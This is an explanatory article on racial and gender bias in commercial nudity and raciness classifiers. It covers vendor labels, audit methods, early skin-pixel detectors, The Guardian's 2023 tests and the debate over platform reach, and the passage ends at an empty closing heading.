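# Racial and gender bias in commercial nudity and raciness classifiers

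## What nudity and raciness classifiers report, and how bias in them is measured

A nudity classifier is software that estimates how likely an image is to show nudity or sexual content. Websites use these classifiers to screen the pictures their users upload, because there are far too many for people to review. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell them as part of their cloud services, and research groups and companies publish others for anyone to download. They are also called "adult" detectors, "NSFW" ("not safe for work") detectors or moderation labels. Many vendors also score "raciness", their word for pictures that are sexually suggestive but not explicit. Journalists and researchers have tested whether these tools treat women and men alike, and whether they treat people with lighter and darker skin alike. The vendors' tools have tended to score women higher than men.

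### One photograph, from upload to decision

Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself in a bikini to a small marketplace site. The site has no classifier of its own, so it sends the file to a cloud vendor. The vendor runs the picture through a model it has already trained (Microsoft calls these "prebuilt models") and returns a few lines of text. An early sample response from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, contains two labels, "Suggestive" and "Female Swimwear Or Underwear", each with a confidence of 83.55 out of 100. When the site receives labels like these, it has not yet taken any action on the photograph.

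The site's code then compares the classifier's score with a threshold. Cloudinary, a company that stores and delivers images for other websites, describes one such system in *Amazon Rekognition AI Moderation*. It sends each upload to Amazon's classifier, Rekognition, and marks the picture approved or rejected based on the result. A person can override that decision. The default threshold is 0.5, and customers can change it for each category. One example raises it to 0.85 for "Female Swimwear or Underwear". A bikini picture that scored 83.55 (0.8355 on Cloudinary's scale) would then no longer be rejected on that label, as it would be under the default.

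Instead of rejecting a picture, a platform can leave it up and show it to fewer people, a practice known as shadowbanning, which The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) describes as often happening without the user's knowledge. It can also send doubtful cases to human reviewers. In AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI*, the sample rule sends a picture to a person if it scores below 98 for "Suggestive" and above 95 for "Female Swimwear or Underwear". AWS explains this as a check on pictures of women in swimwear that the model does not rate as suggestive. This explanation is odd because, if the two scores move together, as they do in the early sample, the rule catches only pictures that score between 95 and 98, which the model rates as very suggestive.

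The vendor's tool therefore scores a photo of a bikini, and the customer decides what score is too high. Amazon emphasizes this division. A spokesperson told The Guardian that Rekognition "does not determine the appropriateness of that content" and only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate. That describes the product fairly, but a customer who keeps the default settings and employs no moderators has in effect let Amazon decide. Outsiders who test the vendor's tool can learn how it scores images but not how any particular platform uses the scores.

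### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon return

SafeSearch is a feature of Google's Cloud Vision service. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. For each category, the customer gets a verbal rating on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with no number. Google Cloud defines adult content as content that may contain nudity, pornographic images or cartoons, or sexual activities. Racy content may include "skimpy or sheer clothing, strategically covered nudity, lewd or provocative poses", as well as close-ups of sensitive parts of the body. Google still used that wording in the August 2026 edition. The definition of racy content doesn't mention women or men, but someone has to judge what counts as skimpy or provocative.

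The medical rating does not change the ratings in the other four categories. The format allows a picture to be rated "very likely" for both medical and adult, so a customer who wants to exempt clinical photographs from filtering has to write a rule for it.

For adult, racy and gory content, Microsoft's Image Analysis service returns a yes-or-no flag and a confidence score between 0 and 1, so a customer can accept Microsoft's cut-off or choose another. Microsoft defines adult images as "explicitly sexual in nature" and racy images as sexually suggestive and often less explicit than adult ones. This defines raciness mainly by contrast with adult content, and again does not mention the sex of the person pictured.

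Some of Amazon's labels specify a sex. Amazon's Rekognition arranges its labels in a tree up to three levels deep and gives each label a confidence from 0 to 100. According to AWS's *ModerationLabel*, the service leaves out anything below 50 unless the customer asks for a different minimum. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* lists the current taxonomy beside the old one. In the current version, "Exposed Female Nipple" belongs to the top-level category "Explicit", while "Exposed Male Nipple" belongs to a milder category, "Non-Explicit Nudity of Intimate parts and Kissing". Swimwear has separate labels for women and men, but both have the same parent category. The older version had a label "Barechested Male" under "Suggestive", so Amazon has long treated a man's bare chest as worth reporting but less serious. Hive, a smaller vendor, makes a similar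 distinction. Hive's *Visual Moderation* puts "shirtless men" in its "suggestive" class and groups female nipples visible through sheer clothing with genitals.

A classifier that followed Amazon's definitions perfectly would still treat a topless woman as explicit and a topless man as something less than explicit, and a tester who counted errors against those definitions would find none. Some of the difference in how these products treat women and men comes from the vendor's written rules, which are themselves open to objection, and the rest comes from errors or unwritten patterns.

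Amazon and Microsoft both describe their scores as the model's confidence that a label fits. The scores don't measure how much sexual content a picture holds, so a racy score of 0.9 does not mean that a picture is twice as racy as one scored 0.45. A 0.9 from Microsoft also need not mean the same as a 90 from Amazon. Google's word ratings are coarser, so two nearly identical pictures can get different ratings and two quite different pictures can get the same one.

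All three products were still in service in the summer of 2026, though Microsoft will retire the Image Analysis API on September 25, 2028. The adult and racy flags belong to the API's older version 3.2, and Microsoft now directs customers who want moderation to the newer Azure AI Content Safety. Google Cloud's list of retired features, *Vision API 淘汰項目*, did not include SafeSearch in July 2026. Amazon still sells image moderation, but it closed the bulk version to new customers from April 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. It did the same with its human-review tool, Augmented AI, on July 30, according to Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026). Existing customers can still use both.

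The models behind these names change too. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* record a new SafeSearch model in February 2020 and another, announced in December 2024, that was to become the default after 90 days. Amazon moved from version 6.1 to version 7 in 2024. A test result therefore depends on the date of the test as well as the product, and the best-known results, from 2023, describe models that Google and Amazon have since replaced.

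### CLIP and embeddings

Many of the freely available classifiers are built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on about 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. CLIP converts an image or a piece of text into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as coordinates. Training moved the embeddings of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart, so a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". A developer can easily make a nudity classifier from CLIP by measuring whether an image lies closer to a phrase such as "a naked person" than to a harmless phrase, which needs no new training, or by training a small classifier on the embeddings of labelled pictures. Both methods rely on CLIP's embeddings, so if pictures of women already lie nearer to sexual words because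 of the text around them on the web, the new classifier starts with that bias.

### Error rates

A classifier returns a number for each image, called the score, and the image is flagged if its score is above a cut-off, called the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that are flagged. Recall is the share of images needing a flag that receive one, and those missed are false negatives.

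Over-flagging means a higher false positive rate for one group than for another. If a hypothetical site receives 10,000 harmless photographs of women and 10,000 of men, and its classifier wrongly flags 200 of the women and 50 of the men, the false positive rates are 2% and 0.5%. Both rates are low, but a harmless picture of a woman is four times as likely to be flagged. If the site also receives 1,000 explicit pictures of each sex, and the classifier catches 950 of the women and 900 of the men, its recall is 95% for women and 90% for men, so it under-detects explicit pictures of men. Both differences can have a single cause, because a model that scores women higher throughout will flag more of their harmless pictures and miss fewer of their explicit ones. Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but lowers recall, and it may not close the gap.

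An average error rate doesn't show how errors are divided between women and men. The false positive rate over the 20,000 harmless pictures is 1.25%. In August 2019 AWS (2019) announced a 68% lower false positive rate for its "Explicit Nudity" and "Suggestive" labels and a 36% lower false negative rate, both "on average". A 68% cut on the invented site would leave 80 of the 250 wrong flags. These could fall on 64 women and 16 men, which would keep the ratio at four to one. They could also fall on 75 women and 5 men, in which case the product would make far fewer errors, but a woman's risk of being wrongly flagged, relative to a man's, would rise from four times to fifteen times.

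False positives are also harder to define for raciness than for explicit content. In an early introduction to SafeSearch, which covers four categories but not yet "racy", Google Cloud described false positives as images flagged as inappropriate "with no explicit content". A tester can check for explicit content by looking at the image, but whether a woman in gym clothes is racy is a matter of judgement. A false positive rate for raciness therefore always depends on whose judgement the tester took as correct.

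### Paired tests and dataset audits

A paired test avoids that problem by comparing scores with each other. The tester submits two images that are alike except for one feature and looks at the difference in their scores. Nobody has to decide whether either picture is truly racy; if two people stand in the same pose in the same sort of underwear, a large difference needs explaining. Such pairs are hard to match, because women's and men's underwear differ in cut, their bodies differ, and photographers light and pose them differently. One of The Guardian's journalists made a closer comparison by photographing himself bare-chested and then in a bra. Because the person stays the same, a change in score is evidence about bras, and only indirectly about women. Even a well-matched pair can't show how often the effect occurs, and a tester can go through many pairs and publish only the striking ones.

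A dataset audit is a better way to measure how often a classifier makes errors for each group. The auditor collects thousands of images, has annotators record whether each one is explicit and who appears in it, runs the classifier on them, and compares error rates between groups. Detecting a small gap requires many images. With 10,000 harmless pictures of each sex, a gap of 1.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. With 100 of each, the margin is about 3 points, twice the gap, so the audit could not distinguish the gap from chance.

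Audits struggle to establish why a classifier scores women and men differently. If the women in the image collection wear swimwear more often than the men, the classifier may be reacting to the swimwear. Auditors can compare women and men in similar clothing or settings, provided that annotators recorded those details. The annotations may also be biased. If annotators see women as more sexual than men, a classifier with the same bias will look accurate.

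Some large studies use these tools without auditing them. *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), by the German broadcaster DW, used SafeSearch to study Google's search engine. DW analysed over 20,000 images and websites, using SafeSearch to tag racy pictures among Google's image results. The software tagged 41 of 100 results for "Brazilian women" and 9 for the same phrase in Portuguese. DW reviewed by hand every picture that SafeSearch had marked as likely to be racy. This checks for wrong flags but gives no estimate of recall, because it can't find the racy pictures that the software missed. If SafeSearch responds differently to women of different appearance, some of that difference would show up in DW's comparisons between nationalities.

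### Perceived gender and skin tone

Auditors seldom know how the people in their images identify, so they use perceived gender, which is the gender that an annotator, or sometimes other software, judged from the picture. In February 2020, Google's Cloud Vision stopped returning the general labels "man" and "woman" because, Google Cloud said, gender "cannot be inferred by appearance". Amazon's moderation labels still depend on such an inference to distinguish female nipples from male ones. Perceived gender is a defensible choice for an audit, since the classifier also has only the picture. But long hair or a dress may determine which group a person is assigned to, and auditors who offer only two options will misplace some people or leave them out.

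Skin tone raises a similar problem, and researchers must also choose a scale. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the older one in 1975 to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, based on whether it burns or tans. It has six types, the two darkest of which were added later. Computer vision researchers adopted it as a colour chart, although it was not designed as one, and it distinguishes light skin more finely than dark. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the alternative, a ten-shade scale with more dark shades, which Google published in 2022. With both scales, annotators judge skin tone from an image, so flash, shade and camera settings can move the same person by a step or more. Studies that group the steps into "lighter" and "darker" also do not all divide them at the same point.

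## Skin-pixel detectors of the 1990s and 2000s

The first programs for detecting nudity looked for skin. They compared the colour of each pixel with the colours of human skin and flagged a picture if the matching area was large enough or had the right shape. They had obvious trouble with faces, sand and dark skin. There is only weak evidence that the bias of current classifiers comes from these programs, and the evidence on the difference between women and men counts against it.

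### Hue, texture and limbs

In *Finding Naked People* (1996), Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler described a program that looks first for skin and then for limbs. They reasoned that skin has a narrow range of hues because blood makes it red and melanin makes it yellow or brown. Skin is also moderately saturated, meaning neither greyish nor vivid, and extra melanin makes it yellower and more saturated. In the small images they used, about 128 by 192 pixels, skin has little visible texture.

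The program turns the red, green and blue values of each pixel (R, G and B, each from 0 to 255) into two numbers. Leaving out a small random term that smooths dark areas, the formulas are:

L(x) = 105 × log₁₀(x + 1)

Rg = L(R) − L(G)

By = L(B) − (L(G) + L(R)) / 2

Rg compares red with green, and By compares blue with the average of the other two. When Rg and By are plotted as a point, hue is the point's direction from the origin and saturation is its distance. In Fleck and Forsyth's *Naked People Skin Filter*, the program marks a pixel as skin if its texture value is at most 5 and its colour falls in either of two ranges: a hue of 110 to 150 degrees with a saturation of 20 to 60, or a hue of 130 to 170 degrees with a saturation of 30 to 130.

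A light brown pixel with R = 200, G = 140 and B = 110 has a hue of 140 degrees and a saturation of 25, so it passes. A pixel about a quarter as bright, with values of 50, 35 and 28, has a hue of 138 degrees and a saturation of 24, so it also passes. Differences between logarithms depend on the ratios of the colour values, which dimming barely changes. Fleck and Forsyth wanted similar results at different brightnesses because they couldn't control the lighting in pictures from the internet.

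The program then enlarges the marked areas slightly to fill in shiny patches, which reflect the colour of the lamp and can look white. If the marked areas then cover at least 30% of the picture, it looks for limbs. It traces edges inside these areas and picks out nearly parallel pairs, which could be the two sides of a forearm or a thigh. It joins such segments into limbs if their widths are similar and their ends meet, then tries to assemble a pair of hips or a trunk with two thighs, rejecting any arrangement that a human skeleton could not produce. The program reports a naked person if it assembles at least one of these groups.

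Fleck and colleagues tested their detector on 138 pictures of naked people and 1,401 control pictures. The skin stage let through 119 of the nudes and 104 of the controls, and the limb stage reduced these to 72 and 48. Recall was therefore 52%, and the false positive rate was 3.4%. Precision, the share of flagged pictures that showed naked people, was 60%.

Precision depends heavily on the share of nudes among the pictures, which was 9% in this test set. On a site where one picture in a thousand is a nude, the same error rates would produce about 65 wrong flags for every right one. The controls were also easy in that 1,241 of the 1,401 came from the California Department of Water Resources and showed landscapes, animals and industrial sites. Only 58 came from a set of pictures of clothed people, mostly of faces. The 3.4% is therefore a poor guide to how often the program would flag holiday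 photographs, and it doesn't show whether the program would flag women more often than men.

### The likelihood ratio

Michael Jones and James Rehg, at a research laboratory of the computer maker Compaq, replaced the hand-set limits with counting. Jones and Rehg, in *Statistical Color Models with Application to Skin Detection*, which appeared at a conference in 1999 and in a journal in 2002, took 13,640 photographs from a crawl of the web. They sorted these into 4,675 with skin and 8,965 without, and marked the skin by hand. This gave them about 80 million skin pixels and 855 million others. They then counted how often each colour occurred in each group. Their program marks a pixel as skin if

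P(colour | skin) / P(colour | not skin) ≥ Θ

The fraction, called a likelihood ratio, divides the share of skin pixels that have this colour by the share of other pixels that have it. The threshold Θ depends on how common skin is and how serious each kind of error would be.

The best version of the program divided red, green and blue into 32 steps each, which makes 32,768 cells. Suppose, using invented counts, that the cell for the light brown pixel above holds 400,000 of 80 million skin pixels and 850,000 of 850 million others. The two shares are 0.5% and 0.1%, so the ratio is 5. With a threshold of 1, the program classifies the pixel as skin, even though more pixels of that colour came from objects than from people.

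With real counts, the program found 80% of skin pixels and wrongly marked 8.5% of the others at one threshold, and found 90% and wrongly marked 14.2% at another. It tended to miss shadowed skin, and it marked wood and copper as skin. No threshold could have removed these errors, because 97% of the colours that occurred in skin pixels also occurred in other pixels.

To score a whole picture, Jones and Rehg reduced it to seven numbers. Five came from the colour tables: the percentage of pixels marked as skin, their average skin probability, the size of the largest connected patch, the number of patches, and the percentage of colours that neither table contained. The other two were the picture's height and width, included because pornographers often frame a standing or reclining figure. They trained a small neural network on 10,679 hand-labelled pictures to turn these numbers into a score between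 0 and 1. At one threshold, the network flagged 85.8% of 5,241 adult images and 7.5% of 13,970 others.

For one early detector, researchers labelled a picture as adult if it showed "exposed genitals or female breasts". Amazon's current labels also distinguish female from male nipples. The early detector's network could not apply this definition because it received only seven numbers about patches of colour, and a man's bare chest can produce much the same numbers as a woman's.

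### Faces, desserts and deserts

Jones and Rehg's most common false positive was a close-up of a face, which fills the frame with one connected patch of skin. A naked baby or a pregnant belly would produce similar numbers, although Jones and Rehg did not report tests on either. The 1996 program might do better with a close-up of a belly, where it would find skin but no limbs, but perhaps not with a baby, which has limbs.

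Other false positives contained no people. In *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes* (1999), Forsyth and Fleck tested the limb-finding program on a larger set of 565 nudes and 4,289 controls, many of them from themed CDs of stock photographs. The skin stage wrongly passed pictures of wood, desert sand, rock, food and animal fur. The complete program flagged 60% of the pictures they sampled from the "Desserts" CD and 40% from one on the Colorado plateau, compared with 15% from "Beautiful women". Each sample had only 20 pictures, so the exact order means little. The program flagged desserts because they had the colour of skin and enough long edges to pass for limbs.

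London's Metropolitan Police described a similar confusion in 2017. Inquirer Technology's *British police AI keeps tagging desert photos as 'nudes'* (2017), citing The Telegraph, reported that software the force used to search suspects' phones and computers for images of child abuse sometimes mistook a desert for an indecent image. The report relies on an official's remark and gives no error rate. The anecdote shows that the old mistake persisted, but it can't establish how the police software worked.

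### Darker skin

The two methods probably treat dark skin differently. The 1996 filter ignores brightness, so a dark pixel can pass if its proportions of red, green and blue are right. Jones and Rehg's table puts light and dark versions of the same hue in separate cells, and each cell's value depends on how many such pixels the photographs contained.

Suppose that the cell for the darker pixel above (50, 35, 28) holds 16,000 of the 80 million skin pixels, or 0.02%. Dark brown is common in furniture, soil and shadows, so suppose the cell also holds 1.7 million of the 850 million other pixels, or 0.2%. The ratio is 0.1, and the pixel doesn't count as skin. If the photographs had included more dark-skinned people and the cell held 320,000 skin pixels, the ratio would be 2 and the pixel would count as skin. A more balanced sample therefore helps, but dark brown remains just as common among the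 non-skin pixels.

Both teams discussed skin colour across ethnic groups, but neither measured errors by group. Jones and Rehg cited research that found skin colours across groups fell within a compact range under controlled lighting, and argued that a large enough sample would account for uncontrolled lighting. Fleck and Forsyth called their test set "heavily biased towards white females" and said that they had used additional images to tune the filter for other races. In their 1999 paper, they wrote that the filter appeared to work equally well on all races. They based this on 58 control pictures of clothed people, who were white, Black, Asian and Indian. The filter marked the face accurately in 18 of these pictures and partly in 12 more. With so few faces and no breakdown by race, they could have missed a large gap in accuracy.

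Later research gives some support for ignoring brightness. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) separated brightness from the other colour information in 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries. They found that almost all the variation between light and dark skin was in brightness. This result is partly circular because they had picked out the skin pixels with a rule that already limited the other colour values, although the values fell in a narrower range than the rule required. The portraits were also evenly lit, unlike most pictures on the web.

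Later researchers knew that skin detectors had trouble with dark skin. Kakumanu's survey of the field (2007) listed ethnicity among the factors that change skin's appearance to a camera, and *Enhanced skin colour classifier using RGB Ratio model* (2012) presented its method as a remedy for classifiers that missed darkened and shadowed skin. Some newer rules still included thresholds that caused this trouble. One branch of the rule in *Human Skin Detection Using RGB, HSV and YCbCr Color Models* (2017) requires a red value above 95, which excludes the darker pixel in the example whatever its hue.

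In *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation*, Xu, Sarkar and Abbott (2022) ran several detectors on photographs with hand-marked skin and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100, for each Fitzpatrick skin type. Jones and Rehg's method scored between 73 and 76 on types II to V, but 65 on type I, the palest, and 47 on type VI, the darkest. The 2017 rule scored about 70 on types II to IV and 47 on type VI.

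Xu and colleagues then tried the detectors on about 40,000 face photographs, divided almost equally among four ethnic groups. Nobody had marked the skin in these photographs by hand, so they calculated the share of the rectangle around each face that each detector marked as skin. Jones and Rehg's method marked 47% for the group labelled Caucasian and 20% for the group labelled African. The measure is rough because the rectangle also contains hair and background, but differences in hair would hardly explain so large a gap.

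A nudity detector that relied on this method would find less skin in a picture of a dark-skinned person and would tend to give it a lower score. As a result, it would tend to wrongly flag fewer pictures of dark-skinned people and miss more explicit ones. Most current classifiers no longer count skin pixels, so finding out whether they behave this way requires separate measurements.

### Descent or rediscovery

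Yahoo's open_nsfw, released in 2016, marks the change to neural networks. It takes in the picture itself, so nobody had to write a rule for skin or choose seven numbers. According to Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1*, Yahoo started from ResNet-50, an existing image-recognition network, and adjusted it to separate safe pictures from unsafe ones. Yahoo engineers Jay Mahadeokar and Gerry Pesavento said they knew of no other open-source model for the task (The Register, 2016). Yahoo has since stopped work on it, but other developers have kept it in use. One of them, in *Open-NSFW 2*, rebuilt it for newer software and described the original as "a favourite choice".

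Current classifiers could have inherited bias directly from skin detectors. A developer might have reused an old program's code, or used an old skin filter to collect or label training pictures, in which case the new network would have learned the filter's mistakes as correct answers. Either would leave evidence, such as shared code or a record of how someone chose the pictures. The first route is unlikely for open_nsfw because it uses a general image-recognition network. The second is possible but unproven, and outsiders can't check it because Mahadeokar and Pesavento withheld the training images, citing the nature of the data. Finding the same kind of mistake in both systems wouldn't prove inheritance, since a network developed without a skin filter could still confuse sand with skin because they look alike.

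The more plausible explanation is that networks relearn the cue for themselves. Most explicit pictures contain a lot of bare skin and most other pictures don't, so a network trained to tell them apart can do better by using it. The cue is strong enough that Jones and Rehg caught most adult images with just seven crude numbers. Xu and colleagues also showed how readily a network comes to depend on colour. They trained one to find skin in colour photographs, and its marks overlapped with the true skin by 81%. On black-and-white versions of photographs from the same collection, the overlap fell to less than 1%. Retraining the network on pictures with altered colours raised the overlap on the black-and-white versions to 69%. The parallel is imperfect because this network was trained to find skin, not nudity, but it learned to depend on colour without being given a colour rule.

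A network that learns the cue afresh also does not necessarily reproduce the old errors in full. Before the retraining, the same network scored 85 on the darkest skin type and between 87 and 92 on the others, a much smaller drop than Jones and Rehg's method showed. To correct a learned bias, a developer would need to change the training pictures or the labels, and looking for leftover skin-filter code would not help.

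Neither explanation accounts well for the difference between women and men. A man in swimming trunks usually shows more skin than a woman in a bikini, so a program that measured skin area would tend to score him higher. The vendors' tools have tended to score the woman higher. Jones and Rehg's seven numbers contained no information that would distinguish a woman's face from a man's. A network could combine bare skin with other signs that it has learned to associate with sexual pictures, and heat maps of newer classifiers, which show the parts of a picture that affect the score, do highlight women's faces.

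## The Guardian's test of Microsoft, Google and Amazon

The best-known evidence that commercial classifiers score women higher than men comes from an investigation by the journalists Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann, which the Guardian published in February 2023 with the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds reporting. They used tools from Microsoft, Google and Amazon to score hundreds of photographs of women and men in underwear, exercising, or having medical tests that involve partial nudity. They concluded that the tools tag women in everyday situations as sexually suggestive and rate them as racier than men in comparable pictures. Some of the individual scores are hard to defend, but the evidence is much weaker on how often such scores occur, and weaker still on whether they reduce anyone's audience.

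### The photographs and their scores

Microsoft's tool gave a photograph of two women in underwear a score of 96% and classified it as racy, but gave one of two men in underwear 14% and classified it as not racy. The photographs are only loosely comparable, since women's underwear usually includes a bra and men's does not.

Two other well-known examples have no male counterpart. One is a photograph of a pregnant belly. Google's tool rated it "very likely" to contain racy content, the top of its five-step scale, and Microsoft's labelled it sexually suggestive with 90% confidence. The other, from the US National Cancer Institute, demonstrates a clinical breast examination. Google's tool again gave its highest rating for raciness, Microsoft's labelled the picture "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classified it as "explicit nudity".

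Microsoft's verdict on the medical photograph is harder to defend than Google's or Amazon's. Google's definition of racy content includes close-ups of sensitive parts of the body, which may well cover a picture of a breast examination. Amazon's current rules count an exposed female nipple as explicit whatever the picture is for, and its older rules were probably similar. Anyone who objects to these two results is objecting to the vendors' definitions. Microsoft's result can't be defended in the same way, because a demonstration of a cancer check is not explicitly sexual on any ordinary reading. The journalists did not report Google's separate medical rating for the picture.

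Microsoft's and Google's competing tools both rated a pregnant belly as racy, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's model. The journalists also tested all three tools on pictures by Bec Wood, an Australian photographer of pregnancy and breastfeeding, and the ratings included racy, nudity and explicitly sexual.

Mauro and Schellmann published scores for a handful of their hundreds of photographs and no averages for women and men, so a reader can't tell whether 96 against 14 is typical or the widest gap they found. In an earlier test, in 2019, the BBC ran the pictures on fashion retailers' websites through Google's tool. According to Grazia's *A Google Algorithm Seems To Think Brands Like Boohoo And Missguided Are Pretty ‘Racy’* (2019), the tool rated as racy 8% of the women's pictures on high-street sites, 16% of those on fast-fashion sites, and 2% of the pictures on the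 seven men's sites. Women's pictures were therefore at least four times as likely to get the rating, and these rates were not based on a selection of striking cases. But the BBC did not match the clothes or the poses, so the women's pictures may simply have been racier.

### The bra experiment

Mauro then tested Microsoft's tool on photos of himself. It gave him a raciness score below 22% when he posed in long trousers with a bare chest. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when the bra was beside him instead.

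This experiment separates the effect of clothing from that of the wearer's sex. An accidental difference between the photos is unlikely to have moved the score by 75 points. The result is also evidence against bare skin as the explanation, because the bra covered part of his chest and a program that measured skin area would have lowered his score.

The bra might account for the whole gap between the two underwear photographs, since a man in a bra scored 97% and two women in underwear scored 96%. But both scores are so close to the maximum that a second cue could hardly have raised them, and a woman's face or figure might still matter a good deal in pictures without a bra. A tester could find out by photographing women and men in the same garment, choosing one that scores somewhere in the middle of the range, perhaps a tight running vest.

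Mauro also tested only one man and one bra, and reported only one vendor's scores. Pictures of men in bras are unusual, and the model's training data may have included few examples outside pornography and jokes. A photo of a bra on a washing line would have been a useful control. The difference between 97% and 99% is too small to mean anything.

Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told The Guardian that the tool treated a bra as "inherently racy" when many women wear one every day. A classifier that does this will mostly penalise women who post pictures, even if it is responding to the underwear and cannot tell women from men.

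### Views on LinkedIn

The investigation grew out of a LinkedIn post that Mauro published in May 2021 with a picture of two women in tube tops. It got 29 views in an hour, compared with his usual 1,000 or so. When he uploaded the same text with a different picture, it got 849. In a later experiment, the photograph of two women in underwear got 8 views in an hour and the one of two men got 655.

Mauro and Schellmann took this as a sign that LinkedIn had suppressed or shadowbanned the women's pictures. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and sells the tool that scored one of those pictures at 96%, so they suggested that biased classifiers might be a "missing link" in explaining shadowbanning. Elsewhere in the article they stated as fact that social media companies had suppressed countless images of women's bodies because of such tools, a claim their evidence does not support.

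Luck alone is a poor explanation for gaps of 29 to 1 and 82 to 1, especially since Mauro knew his usual figure. But reach on LinkedIn varies a lot for no visible reason. In Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird*, a frequent poster compared two recent posts. The one with 343 reactions, comments and reposts got 28,873 impressions, while the one with 251 got 181,026. The same person described posts that did badly in their first hour and took off in their third, which a one-hour count would miss.

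Even if the pictures caused the difference in views, LinkedIn may not have used a racy score. Feeds commonly give more exposure to posts that attract early clicks, which turns a small difference in interest into a large difference in views. LinkedIn members may have reported women in underwear more readily than men. A filter may have held the less-viewed post for human review. If a classifier did reduce the views, it may have been one that LinkedIn built rather than the one its parent company sells. Any of these could have produced 8 views against 655, and one pair of posts isn't enough to determine which did.

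A proper test would need many posts from several accounts, in random order, with the same pictures posted repeatedly to show how much their reach varies by chance. It would also need pictures whose raciness scores don't follow the sex of the person, such as Mauro's photograph with the bra beside him. If LinkedIn shows pictures with high raciness scores to fewer people, that photograph should do poorly, while a picture of a woman in a winter coat should do as well as one of a man in a winter coat.

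LinkedIn's spokesperson, Fred Han, replied that the company uses automated techniques, human reviewers and members' reports to find and remove content that breaks its rules, and that it uses algorithms "responsibly" in its feed. He did not say whether LinkedIn also shows some permitted pictures to fewer people.

In November 2025 women on LinkedIn began a different set of experiments, posting under men's names or changing the gender in their settings. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) collected some of the results. Lucy Ferguson changed her name for a day and reported 818% more impressions than in the previous seven days. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting and reported a 220% rise in people reached. Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which she attributed to LinkedIn now registering her as a Black man. Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible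 AI, answered that its systems do not use gender to decide how widely a post appears. In a passage quoted in Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, she said the company had tested a number of the posts and found no influence of gender on their distribution. She added that a side-by-side comparison of posts "doesn't automatically imply unfair treatment or bias".

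Jain's warning about comparisons also applies to Mauro's posts, but her denial does not, because a classifier can respond to bras without any information about anyone's gender.

### Racy pictures in Instagram feeds

Some people in the investigation had better reason to think a platform was limiting their reach. Instagram told Bec Wood that it was removing some of her photographs and keeping others off its explore tab, where users find accounts they don't yet follow. Carolina Are, a researcher on content moderation who also teaches pole dancing, found in 2019 that her pictures were missing from the explore page and from the hashtag #FemaleFitness, while the men under #MaleFitness seemed unaffected. Instagram had a written rule that female nipples, but not male ones, must be covered, which may explain some of these restrictions. Nothing in the investigation shows that Instagram used any of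 the three vendors' tools. Its owner, Meta, declined to comment.

A larger study of Instagram's main feed points in the opposite direction. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that investigates automated systems, ran it with the European Data Journalism Network in early 2020. They asked 26 volunteers to follow a selection of 37 professionals, 14 of them men, who used Instagram to find clients or advertise brands. A browser add-on opened each volunteer's feed at intervals and recorded which posts were at the top. Kayser-Bril reported in *Undress or fail* that 21% of the professionals' 1,737 posts contained women in bikinis or underwear or bare-chested men. Such posts made up 30% of the posts from these accounts that appeared in the volunteers' feeds. Posts with women in underwear or bikinis were 54% more likely to appear than their share of the posts would predict, and posts with bare-chested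 men were 28% more likely. Pictures of food and landscapes were about 60% less likely.

The researchers sorted the pictures with Google's Cloud Vision, one of the services that Mauro and Schellmann later tested. The methods paper *Undress or fail* (Schacht, 2020) describes the calculation, using a somewhat different selection of the data. Pictures that Google labelled "Brassiere", "Lingerie", "Undergarment" or "Bikini" made up 13.3% of the posts and 20.8% of the sightings in volunteers' feeds. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 1.56, an excess of 56%. For bare-chested men and bodybuilders, the excess was 35%. If Google's software overuses these labels on women, the overuse affects both figures and would not by itself push the ratio above 1.

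Schacht made the same calculation with SafeSearch's racy rating, counting a post if Google rated a picture in it "likely" or "very likely" racy. These posts made up 38.5% of what the professionals published and 48.3% of what the volunteers saw on Instagram. The excess was 23% for accounts run by women and 38% for those run by men, so whether women or men gained more depended on the measure.

The study was small. A few volunteers supplied a large share of the data, and about a third of those with enough data to analyse separately did not show the pattern. Schacht's significance test treated the 3,177 sightings as independent, although they came from only 549 posts, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The volunteers' feeds may also have reflected what people like, since Instagram ranks posts partly by interest. Facebook, as Meta was then called, made that argument, saying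 it ranked posts based on the content and accounts a user had shown an interest in, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear".

A 2015 Facebook patent complicates that answer. Kayser-Bril pointed out that the company's engineers had described a way to predict how engaging a picture would be from several features, including the "state of undress" of the people in it. The patent doesn't show that Instagram used the method. In his 2021 article *Politicians can do well on Instagram. Political posts, less so*, Kayser-Bril wrote that AlgorithmWatch had repeated its finding about scantily clad bodies in a later experiment that took many more factors into account. AlgorithmWatch afterwards shut down its monitoring of Instagram, blaming threats from Facebook.

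The study doesn't refute Wood or Are. It recorded what people saw from accounts they already followed, while Wood's and Are's complaints were largely about the explore page and hashtags, where Instagram shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. A platform could promote a bikini picture to a woman's followers and hide it from everyone else. But the study undermines the assumption that a high racy score always reduces a picture's audience, since a platform can use a measure of undress to promote pictures as well as to hide them.

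### Microsoft's answer, and equal error rates

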